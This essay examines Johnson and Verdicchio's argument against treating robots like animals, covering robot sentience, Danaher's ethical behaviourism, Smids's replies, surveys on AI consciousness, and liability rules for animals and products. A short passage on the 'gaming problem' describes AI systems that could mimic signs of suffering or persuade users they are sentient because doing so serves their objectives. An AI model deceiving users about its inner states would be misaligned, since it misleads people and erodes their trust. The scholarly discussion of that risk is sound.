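# Johnson and Verdicchio's "Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals"

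## Why robots are compared with animals, and what the paper says

The animal–robot analogy is the claim that because robots resemble animals in some ways, rules or judgements about animals can guide thinking about robots. Writers have used it to ask whether anyone can wrong a robot, who should pay when a robot injures somebody, and whether a person who beats a robot will go on to treat other people worse. Deborah G. Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued in *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2018) that the analogy misleads on all three questions.

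Johnson is an emeritus professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia, where she was in the engineering school. Verdicchio works at the University of Bergamo. Johnson had argued earlier that talk of increasingly independent drones and robots may lead the public to believe that no human will answer for what these machines do, according to a summary in the magazine Reason, *Deborah Johnson on Human Responsibility Keeping Robots in Check*. In a short essay, *What Should We Make of Humanoid Robots?*, she also responds to some futurists who treat robots indistinguishable from humans as inevitable. She argues that public reaction has stopped or redirected other technologies, including human cloning and genetically modified food, and that media images shape that reaction.

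So the choice of a comparison is, for her, a practical matter. Johnson and Verdicchio place their article within "responsible robotics", the effort to develop robots with their social implications in view, and they count an accurate description of robots as part of that effort. In a note they cite a principle from a British research council: robots are manufactured artefacts, and designers should keep that fact visible and not exploit vulnerable users by hiding it. The animal analogy worries them because, they think, it tends to blur the line between humans and machines. (This is a slightly surprising charge, since a dog is not a human either. Presumably the thought is that animals already have some moral and legal protection, so that anyone who moves robots from the class of tools to the class of animals has moved them part of the way towards people.)

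Johnson and Verdicchio are mainly concerned with humanoid social robots, which look or act like people and interact with them socially. Johnson's essay describes silicone skin that feels remarkably like human skin, and robots that can make hand gestures, move their eyes and respond to spoken questions. Developers intend such robots for elderly care, childminding, hotel reception and sex. Few people are tempted to treat an industrial robot, such as a welding arm in a car factory, as a pet.

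Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that one can wrong it. Smashing a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour, but most people now believe that beating the neighbour's dog also wrongs the dog. Philosophers call a being that one can wrong a "moral patient". *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, a study of attitudes to robot rights, gives animals as the standard example because they can suffer.

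Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Johnson and Verdicchio describe it slightly differently, as perceiving and feeling. That description could seem to fit some robots, because engineers routinely say that a robot with cameras and touch sensors "senses" or even "feels" its surroundings. Johnson and Verdicchio treat that usage as metaphor. A pressure sensor can register a blow and make a robot's arm pull back, but that doesn't imply that the blow hurt.

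### The case for the comparison

Johnson and Verdicchio accept that robots and animals have much in common. ViSmedia, the University of Bergen research project to which Johnson belonged, published a summary of the article titled *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*. It lists the shared characteristics as otherness, the capacity to make humans attached to them, trainability, and the potential both to help people and to harm them. "Otherness" is the vaguest item. A dog is plainly not a person, but its owner doesn't treat it like a chair, and a companion robot also seems to many people to fall between a person and an object.

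The philosopher John Danaher (2019), in *Are robots like animals?*, notes that the word "animal" covers both sea slugs and chimpanzees, and that people who compare robots with animals mostly have household pets and domesticated animals in mind. His example is the sheepdog, which is both a member of the family and a farm worker. Narrowing the analogy this way makes it much more useful to the people who hold it, because domesticated animals are autonomous things that humans already keep, train, put to work and grow fond of, and that sometimes do damage. Every legal system has had to decide how to deal with them, so if robots are relevantly similar, much of the thinking is already done.

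Before there were robots to compare with animals, René Descartes held that animals were no different from machines. David Calverley (2011) explains in *Analytic Functionalism as a Foundation for the Contention that a Non-Biological Machine* that, on this view, hitting a dog with a hammer had the same moral significance as hitting a clock. Jeremy Bentham replied in the eighteenth century that what counts is whether a creature can suffer, and people began to distinguish animals from machines.

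In papers from 2005 onwards, and then in his thesis, Calverley drew on the animal-rights movement to work out what would entitle an android (for him, a very humanlike robot) to moral consideration. Defenders of animals had listed the traits they thought mattered. The philosopher Tom Regan's list, for example, includes beliefs, desires, memory, a sense of one's own future and an emotional life with pleasure and pain. Calverley argued that if people extend moral consideration to animals because of such traits, they should treat an android that exhibits them as a being with value. He required less for this than for legal personhood. By the same reasoning, he added, some of the experiments engineers conduct on the way to a conscious machine might themselves be immoral. His argument doesn't assume that any existing robot has these traits, and he acknowledged that animals and androids differ.

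Others used the analogy for different purposes. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu (2009) applied it to accidents, proposing that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it carelessly, much as the owner of a domesticated animal is. Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started from the observation that people easily become attached to robots. She proposed giving social robots some legal protections in an earlier paper, which Evan Selinger describes as radical in *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*.

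The analogy can also serve the opposite side. The legal scholar S. M. Solaiman (2017) argued against legal personhood for robots by citing a case in which a judge refused to recognise chimpanzees as persons. Johnson and Verdicchio find this argument too coarse, even though it supports their side. It treats personhood as all or nothing, and so doesn't explain why the law forbids cruelty to animals that are not persons.

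In *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), Harris found that the vast majority of writings on moral consideration for artificial entities discuss the precedent of animals at least briefly, and that opinions differ on whether this precedent helps. The phrase "animal rights" alone appeared in 88 of the works searched, about a third of them.

### Darling's general case

The fullest defence of comparing robots with animals came three years after Johnson and Verdicchio's article, in Kate Darling's *The New Breed* (2021). Darling objects to comparing robots with humans, which she thinks people do constantly and half-consciously, with help from science fiction. She argues that this comparison confuses people about what machines can do, inflates the fear of losing work, raises strange puzzles about responsibility and sets off moral panic about emotional attachment. Her main complaint is that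 it leads to a false determinism, in which people who assume that robots will take over human jobs and friendships stop noticing that somebody is choosing how to design and use the technology.

She argues that animals are a better model. Like robots, they can sense, make their own decisions, act on the world and learn, but they do all this differently from humans. People found them useful because of that difference. Oxen pulled ploughs, pigeons carried messages and dolphins located underwater mines, all of which added to what humans could do alone. People have also related to animals in different ways, treating most as tools and products and a few as friends.

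In an interview with Max Kozlov, *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, Darling gives an example of how the substitution is supposed to work. People worry that a social robot will replace someone's human relationships. Nobody worries about this when an uncle gets a dog, because everyone understands the dog as an addition to his life. If people picture the robot as a kind of animal, they will worry less.

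The comparison is effective at loosening an assumption, but it is much weaker as a prediction. Whether a nursing home uses robots alongside its care workers or instead of them will depend on budgets and managers, and the uncle's dog is no evidence about either. Darling seems to recognize this limit. She presents the comparison as a thought exercise, and she told Kozlov that robots "aren't exactly like animals either". She says her real fear is that companies will use emotionally persuasive robots to exploit people. The uncle's case has no good parallel to this, since no company designed his dog to sell him things.

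She doesn't answer or name Johnson and Verdicchio where she sets out this general case, and she concedes the fact they most insist on, that animals are alive and can feel, whereas robots "suffer no differently than a kitchen blender". She holds that animals are a better model for robots than humans are, while Johnson and Verdicchio hold that animals are a misleading model. Both views could be right, because the better of two models can still mislead.

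Darling and Johnson and Verdicchio still disagree, partly about the animal comparison's effects. Darling expects it to make people less likely to think of robots as humans, while Johnson and Verdicchio expect it to make them more likely to. They also disagree about how much the comparison can support. Darling's book has a chapter on assigning responsibility for autonomous decisions and another on why one shouldn't kick a robot. On such subjects, a reader wants to know what the rule should be and whether the rule for animals is a good guide to it, not just to see robots in a new way.

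### The thesis, and a way to test it

Johnson and Verdicchio's answer is that it is not. They grant the shared features and then point to what they call the fundamental difference: animals are living, sentient organisms, and robots are machines that people make. In their view this difference defeats the analogy on three questions:

- whether humanoid robots have moral status;
- who is legally liable for the harm that robots do;
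- whether the way people treat humanoid robots affects the way they treat one another.

The "fundamental difference" combines two differences that Johnson and Verdicchio tend to state together. They maintain that animals can suffer and robots cannot, and they point out that humans create robots from the ground up. These differences are separable, since being manufactured does not by definition prevent a thing from feeling. The capacity to suffer matters most for moral status, while the fact that humans create robots matters most for liability.

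The point about authorship is older than the paper. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2015) compared building a robot to writing a novel or building a house, and contrasted it with having a child, whom evolution and culture shape much more than parents do. Bryson wrote that, within the limits of physics and computation, designers can define everything about a robot, including its goals and what it is capable of knowing. That claim is hard to maintain about machines that learn much of their behaviour from data, but Johnson and Verdicchio come close to making it. They write that humans create robots entirely, understand the electronic circuitry completely and write the software, and that even machines that learn depend heavily on people to set them up and train them. They grant that robots are products with some degree of unpredictability.

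A difference like this doesn't by itself defeat an analogy, since any two things differ somehow and people often reason well from imperfect analogies. Johnson and Verdicchio cite several papers from the psychology of analogy, including one by Keith Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh (1987) on surface and structural similarity. Roughly, a similarity is structural if the shared features help to produce the answer that one wants to carry over from the familiar case to the new one, and surface if they don't. Surface similarities often bring the familiar case to mind, so an analogy can feel compelling and still be useless.

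Dolphins and sharks both have streamlined bodies and fins. We can learn a lot from sharks about why dolphins move through water so easily, because the shape explains it. But sharks would give us the wrong answer about whether dolphins can stay underwater all day, because that depends on having gills or lungs and has nothing to do with shape. Sharks have gills and dolphins have lungs. The resemblance is therefore structural when the question is about movement, but only a surface one when the question is about breathing.

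The question, then, is whether the features robots share with animals explain the conclusion someone wants to carry over. Suppose the conclusion is that it is wrong to hurt them. If hurting a dog is wrong because the dog suffers, then trainability and usefulness are surface features here, even if a robot has both. Attachment is a trickier case because it is a fact about the owner as much as about the dog.

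Some evidence suggests that people do judge robots by their appearance. Participants in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of reactions to the abuse of robots, argued differently depending on the robot's body. They discussed property and whether the robot was sentient when it was a six-legged, spider-like machine. When it was a humanoid, they discussed what the act revealed about the person doing it. Many judged the abuse of an animal-like robot from the manufacturer Unitree as though the robot stood in for a living creature. Presumably none of these robots was more able to suffer than the others, so if suffering is what matters, the participants were responding to the wrong thing. They also compared the animal-like robot to an animal more readily than they did the humanoid, though Johnson and Verdicchio mainly have humanoids in mind.

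But the test doesn't automatically favour Johnson and Verdicchio. A robot's appearance may be irrelevant to what it is owed, yet be the feature that matters for how it affects the people around it. The test also applies to their own "fundamental difference", that a dog is alive and a robot is not. This difference counts against the analogy only where being alive is part of the reason for the rule about dogs, and that has to be shown separately for moral status, liability and the effects of cruelty.

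## Moral status and whether robots can suffer

Johnson and Verdicchio grant that robots share several features with animals, but they think none of those features is the reason a dog has moral status. Their argument, in a form close to the one John Danaher gives it in *Are robots like animals?*, goes like this:

1. Animals can suffer.
2. Animals have moral status because they can suffer.
3. Robots do not suffer, and future robots will not suffer either.
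4. So the analogy with animals gives no reason to think that robots have moral status.

Most people accept premise 1 for at least some animals. For premise 2, DeGrazia (2020) explains that a being that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences has interests because its life can go well or badly for it.

Premise 2 is more doubtful as a general account of moral status. A Kantian might hold that moral status depends on the capacity to reason, and a robot could conceivably reason without feeling anything. Johnson and Verdicchio accept this. They reply that people who make this argument don't generally rely on the analogy with animals, and Danaher agrees. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude only that the analogy fails, which leaves open whether robots could acquire moral status in some other way.

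Nearly all the disagreement is about Premise 3. The premise is that present robots do not suffer, and that future robots won't either because it is unclear what "suffering" could mean in a robot except as a metaphor.

The claim about present robots rests on what engineers know about the machines. Pain researchers distinguish pain, which is an experience, from nociception, which is a reflex response to something harmful. Sharkey (2024), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, describes several robots that have something like the reflex. Kuehn and Haddadin built an "artificial robot nervous system" that turns a collision into spiking signals, and the robot arm pulls back from the object when the signals are strongest. Affetto, a robot that resembles a child, winces when the pressure of a touch passes a threshold. Simroid, a robot for training dentists, yelps when a student pokes it too hard. In each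 case the designers can explain the whole response without mentioning a feeling. (A sufficiently patient neuroscientist might one day do the same for a dog, so this can't be the entire argument. But there are other reasons to think that the dog feels something, and nobody has offered any for Simroid.)

The claim about future robots has much less support. Johnson and Verdicchio write that "even those of the future will not suffer", but concede that future robots may have states that people equate with suffering. They add that if sentience, suffering and consciousness are independent of each other in a robot, they will be fundamentally different from what humans and some animals have. They seem to think an engineer could install a pain signal without installing anything that the signal would matter to. That worry is reasonable for a robot whose makers add such features one at a time, but it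 doesn't apply to a robot in which the features arise together.

The point about meaning is even weaker. We seem to understand the claim that an octopus suffers, although its nervous system is very unlike ours and nobody can be certain the claim is true. Saying that a robot suffers would mean the same thing, that its condition feels bad to it. We may not know how to check this or how to build such a robot, but neither problem makes the claim a metaphor. Danaher complains that Johnson and Verdicchio assert their view here categorically and give little reasoning for it, and he seems to be right about future robots.

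### Danaher's argument from behaviour

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher also gives a more ambitious reply, which he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues roughly as follows. Suppose that a being's moral status depends on its sentience. Nobody can observe another creature's pain directly, but people can see that a dog yelps when someone hurts it and recoils from things that hurt it. They treat this as enough to believe that the dog feels pain and that they have duties towards it. If a robot consistently behaves in the same ways, they must either accept the same duties towards the robot or admit that the behaviour wasn't good enough evidence in the dog's case. If they admit that, they will have to rely on some other observable pattern, which a robot might also display.

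Danaher's view is about evidence. He agrees that sentience is what ultimately matters, and he doesn't claim that pain is nothing more than yelping. He also counts anything an outsider can observe as behaviour, including brain activity. This makes his position less extreme than its name suggests, but also harder to define precisely.

Danaher does not think that a single yelp proves a robot is suffering. If a friend limps into your office complaining about a sore leg, and the next day you see him running up and down the street, you have good behavioural grounds for thinking that he was faking. A robot's behaviour could give you similar grounds. But Danaher rejects the idea that a consistent performance is fake merely because the performer lacks some hidden inner essence.

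He offers a story to people who think robots are simply made of the wrong stuff. You wake up one morning to learn that your spouse of twenty years is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with a silicon-based biology. Your spouse is as loving as ever, and it would be remarkably cruel to decide that he or she no longer matters. The story works well against the view that only carbon-based creatures can have moral status. It is less useful for thinking about robots, because nobody designed the alien to act like a loving spouse.

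Danaher concludes, against Johnson and Verdicchio, that one has to look at how a particular robot behaves before denying that it is sentient. He thinks the threshold for moral status may be low and that robots may cross it soon, but he doesn't conclude that any existing robot has the moral status of a dog.

### Smids's objections

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, makes four objections that build on one another. He starts with how people infer pain from behaviour. Danaher often describes this step as a comparison, in which a robot that acts like a dog deserves what a dog deserves. Smids imagines a robot that finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit and wags its tail like a dog. No real animal behaves like this, so the comparison can't settle whether the robot feels pain. But if a robot dog with the same internal processing feels pain, this robot presumably does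 too. Smids concludes that the argument is better understood as an inference to the best explanation. When a dog screams, shrinks away and afterwards avoids the person who hit it, the best explanation is that the blow hurt.

If that is how the inference works, Smids argues, Danaher can't stay neutral about what gives a being moral status. "It has moral status" doesn't explain why a dog screams, whereas "it is in pain" does. So one has to decide that pain is what matters before one can tell which behaviour is relevant. (Screaming presumably is, and sweating presumably isn't.)

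Smids's remaining objections are his strongest. He argues that someone who wants the best explanation has no reason to look only at behaviour. A robot dog that behaves just like a real one may scream because it feels pain, or because its designers made it simulate a scream. Smids finds the second explanation far more plausible, since nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and adding the feeling would complicate the design without improving what the robot does.

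Smids thinks the robot's physical make-up is evidence too. A real dog has nerves and a brain, and it shares evolutionary ancestry with humans, who know from their own case that bodies of this kind can feel pain. He argues that we know biological brains can support feeling but don't know this about silicon ones, though he doesn't claim that silicon never could.

Danaher, in *What Matters for Moral Status*, agrees with part of this. He concedes that he can't be strictly neutral, but thinks he can come close as long as the property that matters is a mental one. He also accepts inference to the best explanation. But he argues that other kinds of evidence are less reliable than behaviour and so don't override behavioural evidence.

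On design, Danaher had already pointed out that people breed animals selectively and that a genetically engineered baby would matter as much as any other baby. Smids can accept both points. He claims only that knowing how a designer produced some behaviour affects what the behaviour is evidence of, which leaves open whether a designed thing can have moral status. His claim seems correct, and the baby is no counterexample, because altering its genes would not give us a rival explanation of its crying.

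### The gaming problem

Someone deliberately gave Smids's robot dog its scream. Many newer systems learn their behaviour from data, without a designer writing out each response, but a different form of the rival explanation still applies to them.

Researchers writing on The Ethics Blog (2025) describe what they call the gaming problem. Apparent signs of feeling in artificial systems are unreliable because developers train these systems on human-generated data so that they reflect human traits. A language model trained on human descriptions of pain can produce a moving description of pain whether or not it feels any. In a passage from their essay on animal sentience, reproduced by LSE (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch add that persuading users it is sentient could serve many of a system's objectives, even if it isn't sentient.

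We can put the difference between a dog and such a system in terms of probability. Some behaviour *B* supports the hypothesis that a thing is in pain only to the extent that the ratio

P(*B* | pain) / P(*B* | no pain)

is greater than 1. For a dog with an injured leg the ratio is large, because it is hard to see why an animal that felt nothing would limp, guard the wound, and then stop doing both after a dose of painkiller. For a system whose makers trained it to reproduce human expressions of pain, the expressions are about as likely either way, and the ratio is close to 1.

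A ratio of 1 means only that the behaviour doesn't help us decide whether the machine feels anything, not that the machine feels nothing. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, accepts the same point about chatbots, which might be conscious even if people attribute consciousness to them for bad reasons.

Danaher answers that people can game any test of a mental capacity. Suspects beat lie detectors by controlling their breathing or clenching their muscles, and people can fool brain scans too. He thinks the best anyone can do is keep updating the tests and insist on many different criteria. That is sensible advice, but these suspects are exceptions, because people's bodies mostly do reveal when they are lying. A system that learned from human text acquired its behaviour through imitation, so adding more behavioural criteria won't help much if the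 training data cover those as well.

Johnson and Verdicchio don't need to prove that robots can't suffer. They could make a better argument, which is that the same yelp is good evidence of pain in a dog but poor evidence of it in a robot, so we can't infer that a robot is in pain because it yelps like a dog.

### Borrowing the methods of animal research

In an extract on YFile (2023), Andrews and Birch respond to the problem by turning to comparative psychologists, who study animal minds and have long faced a similar question. These scientists have no single decisive test for sentience, so they look for many markers in an animal's behaviour and physiology. Perhaps their methods could be useful for robots even if their conclusions about animals don't carry over.

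In *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?*, Shevlin (2021) proposes assessing an artificial system by the mechanisms that produce its behaviour. He counts the system as a moral patient to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with beings, such as animals, that we already regard as moral patients. His examples include memory for particular past events and an internal system that registers events as desirable or undesirable.

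Shevlin imagines a deep-sea slug that behaves as though it is in pain, but whose behaviour comes from mechanisms in its skin and not from a central nervous system. Most people would hesitate to believe that this slug suffers. Shevlin also cites a somewhat similar real case, a study in which chickens without a functioning cerebrum still showed pain-related behaviour. His test does not settle the question for all robots at once, because a robot would qualify if it had the relevant mechanisms, but not on the basis of its behaviour alone.

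Danaher objects that scientists learned what parts of the brain do by watching behaviour, for instance by seeing what people could no longer do after an injury. Evidence about mechanisms is therefore indirect behavioural evidence, and it's "behaviour all the way down". But a measure can later correct the evidence people first used to check it. People presumably came to trust thermometers because the readings matched what felt hot and cold, and now they trust the thermometer over a feverish patient who says he is freezing. A better objection to Shevlin is that scientists have connected these mechanisms with experience only in living creatures, so nobody knows whether a memory system in software comes with any experience.

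Sharkey describes experiments in which Braithwaite and Sneddon injected some trout with bee venom, some with vinegar and some with harmless saline, and only handled a fourth group. The trout given venom or vinegar behaved as if in distress, and stopped when the researchers gave them morphine. Some scientists still maintain that these behaviours were reflexes. Researchers have used work like this to draw up criteria for animal pain. They check whether the brain areas that regulate motivation process signals from harmful stimuli, whether heart rate or hormones change, whether the animal guards its wound, and whether painkillers reduce these effects. They also check whether the animal will learn to give itself a painkiller, and whether it weighs avoiding harm against other things it wants.

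Sharkey finds that robots meet few of these criteria, and she sees no reason to think that current or near-future robots can feel pain. She also doubts that robots further in the future could, since a robot has no nervous system and no living body that maintains itself.

Sharkey's conclusion about present robots is convincing, but the criteria are odd ones to apply to a machine. Morphine does nothing to a robot, which shows only that the robot isn't an animal. Judged by behaviour alone, machines do rather well. Sharkey describes a Nao, a small humanoid robot, whose software let it avoid a black object that had earlier struck its arm. In *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines and the difficulty of knowing*, Dawkins writes that simple machines could easily meet all eight of the criteria for sentience proposed by Crump and colleagues. She meant this as a reason for doubt about crabs, but it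 is equally a problem for using such criteria on robots, which fail if the criteria require biology and may pass if they don't. The criteria are informative about trout because a trout, with its nerves and distant kinship to us, was already a plausible candidate for sentience.

### Relationships, and the interests of animals

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think that this search for inner properties is a mistake. On their relational view, as Sharkey summarises it, what we owe a robot depends on our relationship with it, so a robot that has a name and lives in someone's home as a companion should have moral status whether or not it can feel. Johnson and Verdicchio could reply by pointing to a stray dog. Nobody has named it or taken it in, yet a person who kicks it wrongs it, and the obvious reason is that the kick hurts. A relationalist might answer that the stray does have a relationship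 with whoever meets it, but then it is hard to explain why a doll in the street doesn't, without mentioning something about the dog itself. Companies also design companion robots to win affection, so on this view a manufacturer could create moral status by being good at its job. (One can object to cruelty towards robots without the relational view, since the indirect argument doesn't need robots to be sentient either.)

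Parviainen and Turja (2021), in *Toward Abiozoomorphism in Social Robotics?*, want to keep the line between living beings and machines partly for the sake of animals. They are answering scholars who would count social robots, along with pets, as "companion species". They argue that people want a companion that stays by choice, and an uncaged pet can usually leave. A robot wants nothing, and seems to want company only because its designers gave it the movements of a creature that does. They are troubled that some robots have received birth certificates and honorary citizenship while people still treat most animals as objects with production value. They don't regard social robots as mere tools, and they coin the word "abiozoomorphism" for a separate category of lifeless things with animal-like qualities. Johnson and Verdicchio fear that the analogy between robots and animals gives robots too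 high a status, whereas Parviainen and Turja also fear that it demeans animals. It isn't obvious that concern for robots comes at the expense of animals, and they don't measure whether it does. If it does, that is a reason for caution even before we know whether robots can feel.

### Future robots and recent work on AI consciousness

The arguments from design, from gaming and from the criteria for animal pain all support the claim that present robots do not suffer, or at least that we have no good reason to think they do. They don't show that robots never will, and some of the research that Smids and Sharkey describe makes that prediction look risky. Warwick grew networks of neurons from rat foetuses, connected them to robots, and speculated that a network with as many neurons as a human brain might be conscious. Man and Damasio proposed building machines with vulnerable bodies that regulate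 their own condition, which is close to what Sharkey says robots lack. Nobody has shown that either kind of machine would feel anything. But the contrast between organisms and machines is much less sharp for a robot with living neurons, and it would be strange to insist in advance that such a robot could feel pain only in a metaphorical sense.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. They defined "subjective experience" as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives and feels things. They asked some respondents for the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. They also asked how likely it was that no such system would ever exist.

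| Median probability | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Exists by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Exists by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The median researcher thus agrees with Johnson and Verdicchio about the present but not the future. However, a sizeable minority must think it quite likely that no AI system will ever have experiences, because the mean probability of "never" was 29% among researchers and 37% among the public, far above the medians.

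These forecasts can't show that a feeling machine is possible, and most of the people who made them don't study consciousness. They also cover any AI system and any kind of experience, not only robots and suffering. A robot that was conscious but not sentient, a possibility DeGrazia considers, would count as a "yes" in this survey even though nothing could feel good or bad to it. Still, most of these researchers put the chance of a machine with experiences by 2100 above 50%, so they evidently don't regard the idea as a metaphor.

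Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether people could tell if an AI system had subjective experience. Both groups gave a median of 60%, which may be optimistic because AI systems will have incentives to game the behavioural signs of consciousness. Already in 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that one of the company's language models showed signs of sentience, and he sought legal representation for it. According to an essay on Closer To Truth, a growing number of users have since claimed that their AI assistants or companions are conscious or have real feelings. Because of the incentives to game behavioural signs, Birch recommends testing such claims by looking at deeper features of a system's architecture. The blogger at Meditations on Digital Minds agrees that tests should include these features.

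## Who answers for harm done by a robot

Someone injured by a robot wants to know who will pay, whether or not the robot can feel. Courts have long had to answer the same question about animals. Danaher's *Are robots like animals?* gives the example of a horse that gets loose and runs wild through a farmers' market. Legal systems commonly make the owner pay on one of two grounds. Under strict liability, he pays even if he meant no harm and took precautions, while under negligence he pays only if he failed to take proper care, for example by leading a nervous horse through a crowd on a worn rope.

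The *Animals Act 1971*, which covers England and Wales, makes the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, strictly liable for the damage it does. A keeper is anyone who owns the animal or has it in their possession. For ordinary species such as dogs and horses, the keeper is strictly liable only if all of the following are true:

- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to do unless somebody restrained it, or was likely to be severe.
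- That likelihood came from a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or that the species normally shows only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew about the characteristic.

Deka Chambers' *Briefing PI July 2021* (2021) reports that judges have called this part of the Act "oracular and opaque" and "grotesque", which is a reason for caution about borrowing these conditions for robots.

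### The "robots as animals" framework

Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed in 2009 that owners should be liable for supervising their robots carelessly. They start from the fact that neither animals nor robots are fully predictable. Even the best horse trainer can't control a horse at every moment, and even the best programmer can't predict everything a semi-autonomous robot will do, but this doesn't excuse the person in charge.

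In 2010 Kelley and colleagues revised the framework to separate dangerous robots from safe ones. With dangerous dogs in mind, they suggested that bans or restrictions might be appropriate for dangerous robots. This extends the analogy beyond compensation, since a ban applies before the robot has hurt anyone.

The 2009 proposal is more modest than its name suggests. Someone who parks a car on a hill and forgets the handbrake is also negligent, and we can see why without comparing the car to a horse. The comparison with animals adds little unless we also borrow strict liability.

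Johnson and Verdicchio agree that people should be liable for what robots do, and they think strict liability and negligence are both relevant. On their view, these concepts apply because robots are manufactured products that are somewhat unpredictable, not because robots resemble domestic animals. They conclude that "animals are not a good model" here because a dog's owner trains an animal that no one manufactured, whereas a manufacturer creates the robot, and then the manufacturer, the buyer or both may train it.

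The reason matters because it affects who pays. Johnson and Verdicchio stress that a horse is alive, but that seems irrelevant here. We hold the keeper liable because he chose to keep something that moves by itself and can hurt people, and because he is usually in the best position to restrain it. All of that can also be true of a robot's owner, but the animal model leaves out the manufacturer.

### A delivery robot under three rules

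Suppose a florist buys a delivery robot that learns routes by following her on her rounds. She often cuts through an alley that opens onto a busy pavement, and because she can hear people coming, she rarely slows down. The robot learns to leave the alley at the same speed, and one day it breaks a pedestrian's hip.

If the law treated the robot as an animal, the florist would be its keeper. A small delivery robot is presumably more like a dog than a tiger, so she would be strictly liable only if she knew about its habit. If she had already seen it shoot out of the alley, she would have to pay, even if she had since added a flashing light. If this was the first time, she would owe nothing under this rule.

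To win a negligence claim, the pedestrian would have to show that someone failed to take proper care. That could be the florist, for teaching the robot a route without checking how it drove there, or the manufacturer, for selling the robot without testing what it would learn from a hurried owner. Both might have to pay damages, but neither would if both had been careful.

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for injuries that a defective product causes, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect. Software counts as a product, and a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. An explanatory paragraph in the final draft, *Directive of the European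 Parliament and of the Council* (2024), adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that this behaviour causes. So the pedestrian could argue that a robot that can't hear people coming shouldn't copy the speed of someone who can.

The manufacturer could reply that the florist taught the robot badly, but under the directive a third party's contribution doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the pedestrian. A person who substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service can become a manufacturer too, but generally only if the original manufacturer didn't foresee the change in its risk assessment. A company that sells a route-learning robot should foresee that it will learn routes, so the florist probably wouldn't become a manufacturer by teaching it.

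| Rule | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper of an ordinary animal | Florist | She knew about the robot's unusual habit |
| Keeper of a dangerous animal | Florist | The robot caused the injury |
| Negligence | Florist, manufacturer or both | They failed to take proper care |
| Product liability | Manufacturer | A defect in the robot caused the injury |

(No court would choose between exactly these rules, since the Act covers England and Wales and the directive covers the EU. The comparison is between kinds of rule.)

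The analogy makes the biggest difference when the fault is in the design. Suppose every robot of this model copies its owner's speed. Under EU product law, this shared habit helps the pedestrian's claim, because a court can find a robot defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Under the rule for ordinary animals, it may weaken her claim, because a habit that the whole "species" shares is not an unusual characteristic, unless the robots show it only in particular circumstances. The manufacturer isn't a keeper unless it leases its robots out and so still owns them.

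However, the rule for tigers could help her if the robot was as safe as anyone has a right to expect and everyone involved was careful. She would then get nothing under product liability or negligence. A tiger's keeper has to pay if the tiger bites someone, even though a tiger that bites isn't defective. A legislature could copy that rule for robots that it considers especially dangerous. It wouldn't need the analogy with animals to do so, because strict liability doesn't require autonomy. American courts already impose it for some uses of explosives and hazardous chemicals, as Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* explains.

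### Danaher's objections

Danaher thinks the contrast between natural animals and artificial robots is a distraction. He points to selective breeding, and also notes that engineers inherit their materials and techniques from earlier engineers. In that respect they are rather like a trainer, who starts with whatever dog he can get.

Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, defends the contrast. She argues that breeders and trainers always work with an existing biological nature that they can never entirely replace, whereas people engineer the whole of a machine's nature. She uses this to argue that a guide dog can bear some moral responsibility while a robot can't. This is an odd basis for a rule about compensation, because people don't seek compensation from the dog itself.

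I̶t is possible to give a better answer without mentioning nature.

A manufacturer can test a robot thoroughly before selling any copies, build in a speed limit, and later send a correction to every robot it has sold. A breeder can do very little of this with puppies. This difference would still matter if dogs were entirely artificial. The European Union relies on a similar idea when it treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates.

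Danaher also denies that makers fully understand their robots. Teams build them out of hardware and software that other people made, and some of the software is opaque to everyone. And he doesn't think that understanding how something works makes a person responsible for what it does. Scientists have mapped the neural circuitry of the worm *C. elegans*, but they aren't responsible for what the worms do.

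He is right about the facts, and Johnson and Verdicchio would do better to drop the claim to complete knowledge. They can argue instead that a company that sells a machine it doesn't fully understand has chosen to expose other people to that risk. The scientists who mapped the worm did nothing comparable. The directive mostly fits this answer. When a case is too complex to prove in the usual way, the court must presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was in its control. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances.

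A more practical argument for the analogy is that it may persuade people who think a robot's autonomy excuses its maker. Danaher replies to them that horses are autonomous and we still hold their owners liable. This shows that a victim can still have someone to sue when the cause of the harm is autonomous. But in the horse's case the owner is the one held liable, so a manufacturer hoping to avoid liability could accept the comparison. Legislators can also reject the excuse directly. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a California law signed in October 2025 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves other defences in place and doesn't create strict liability.

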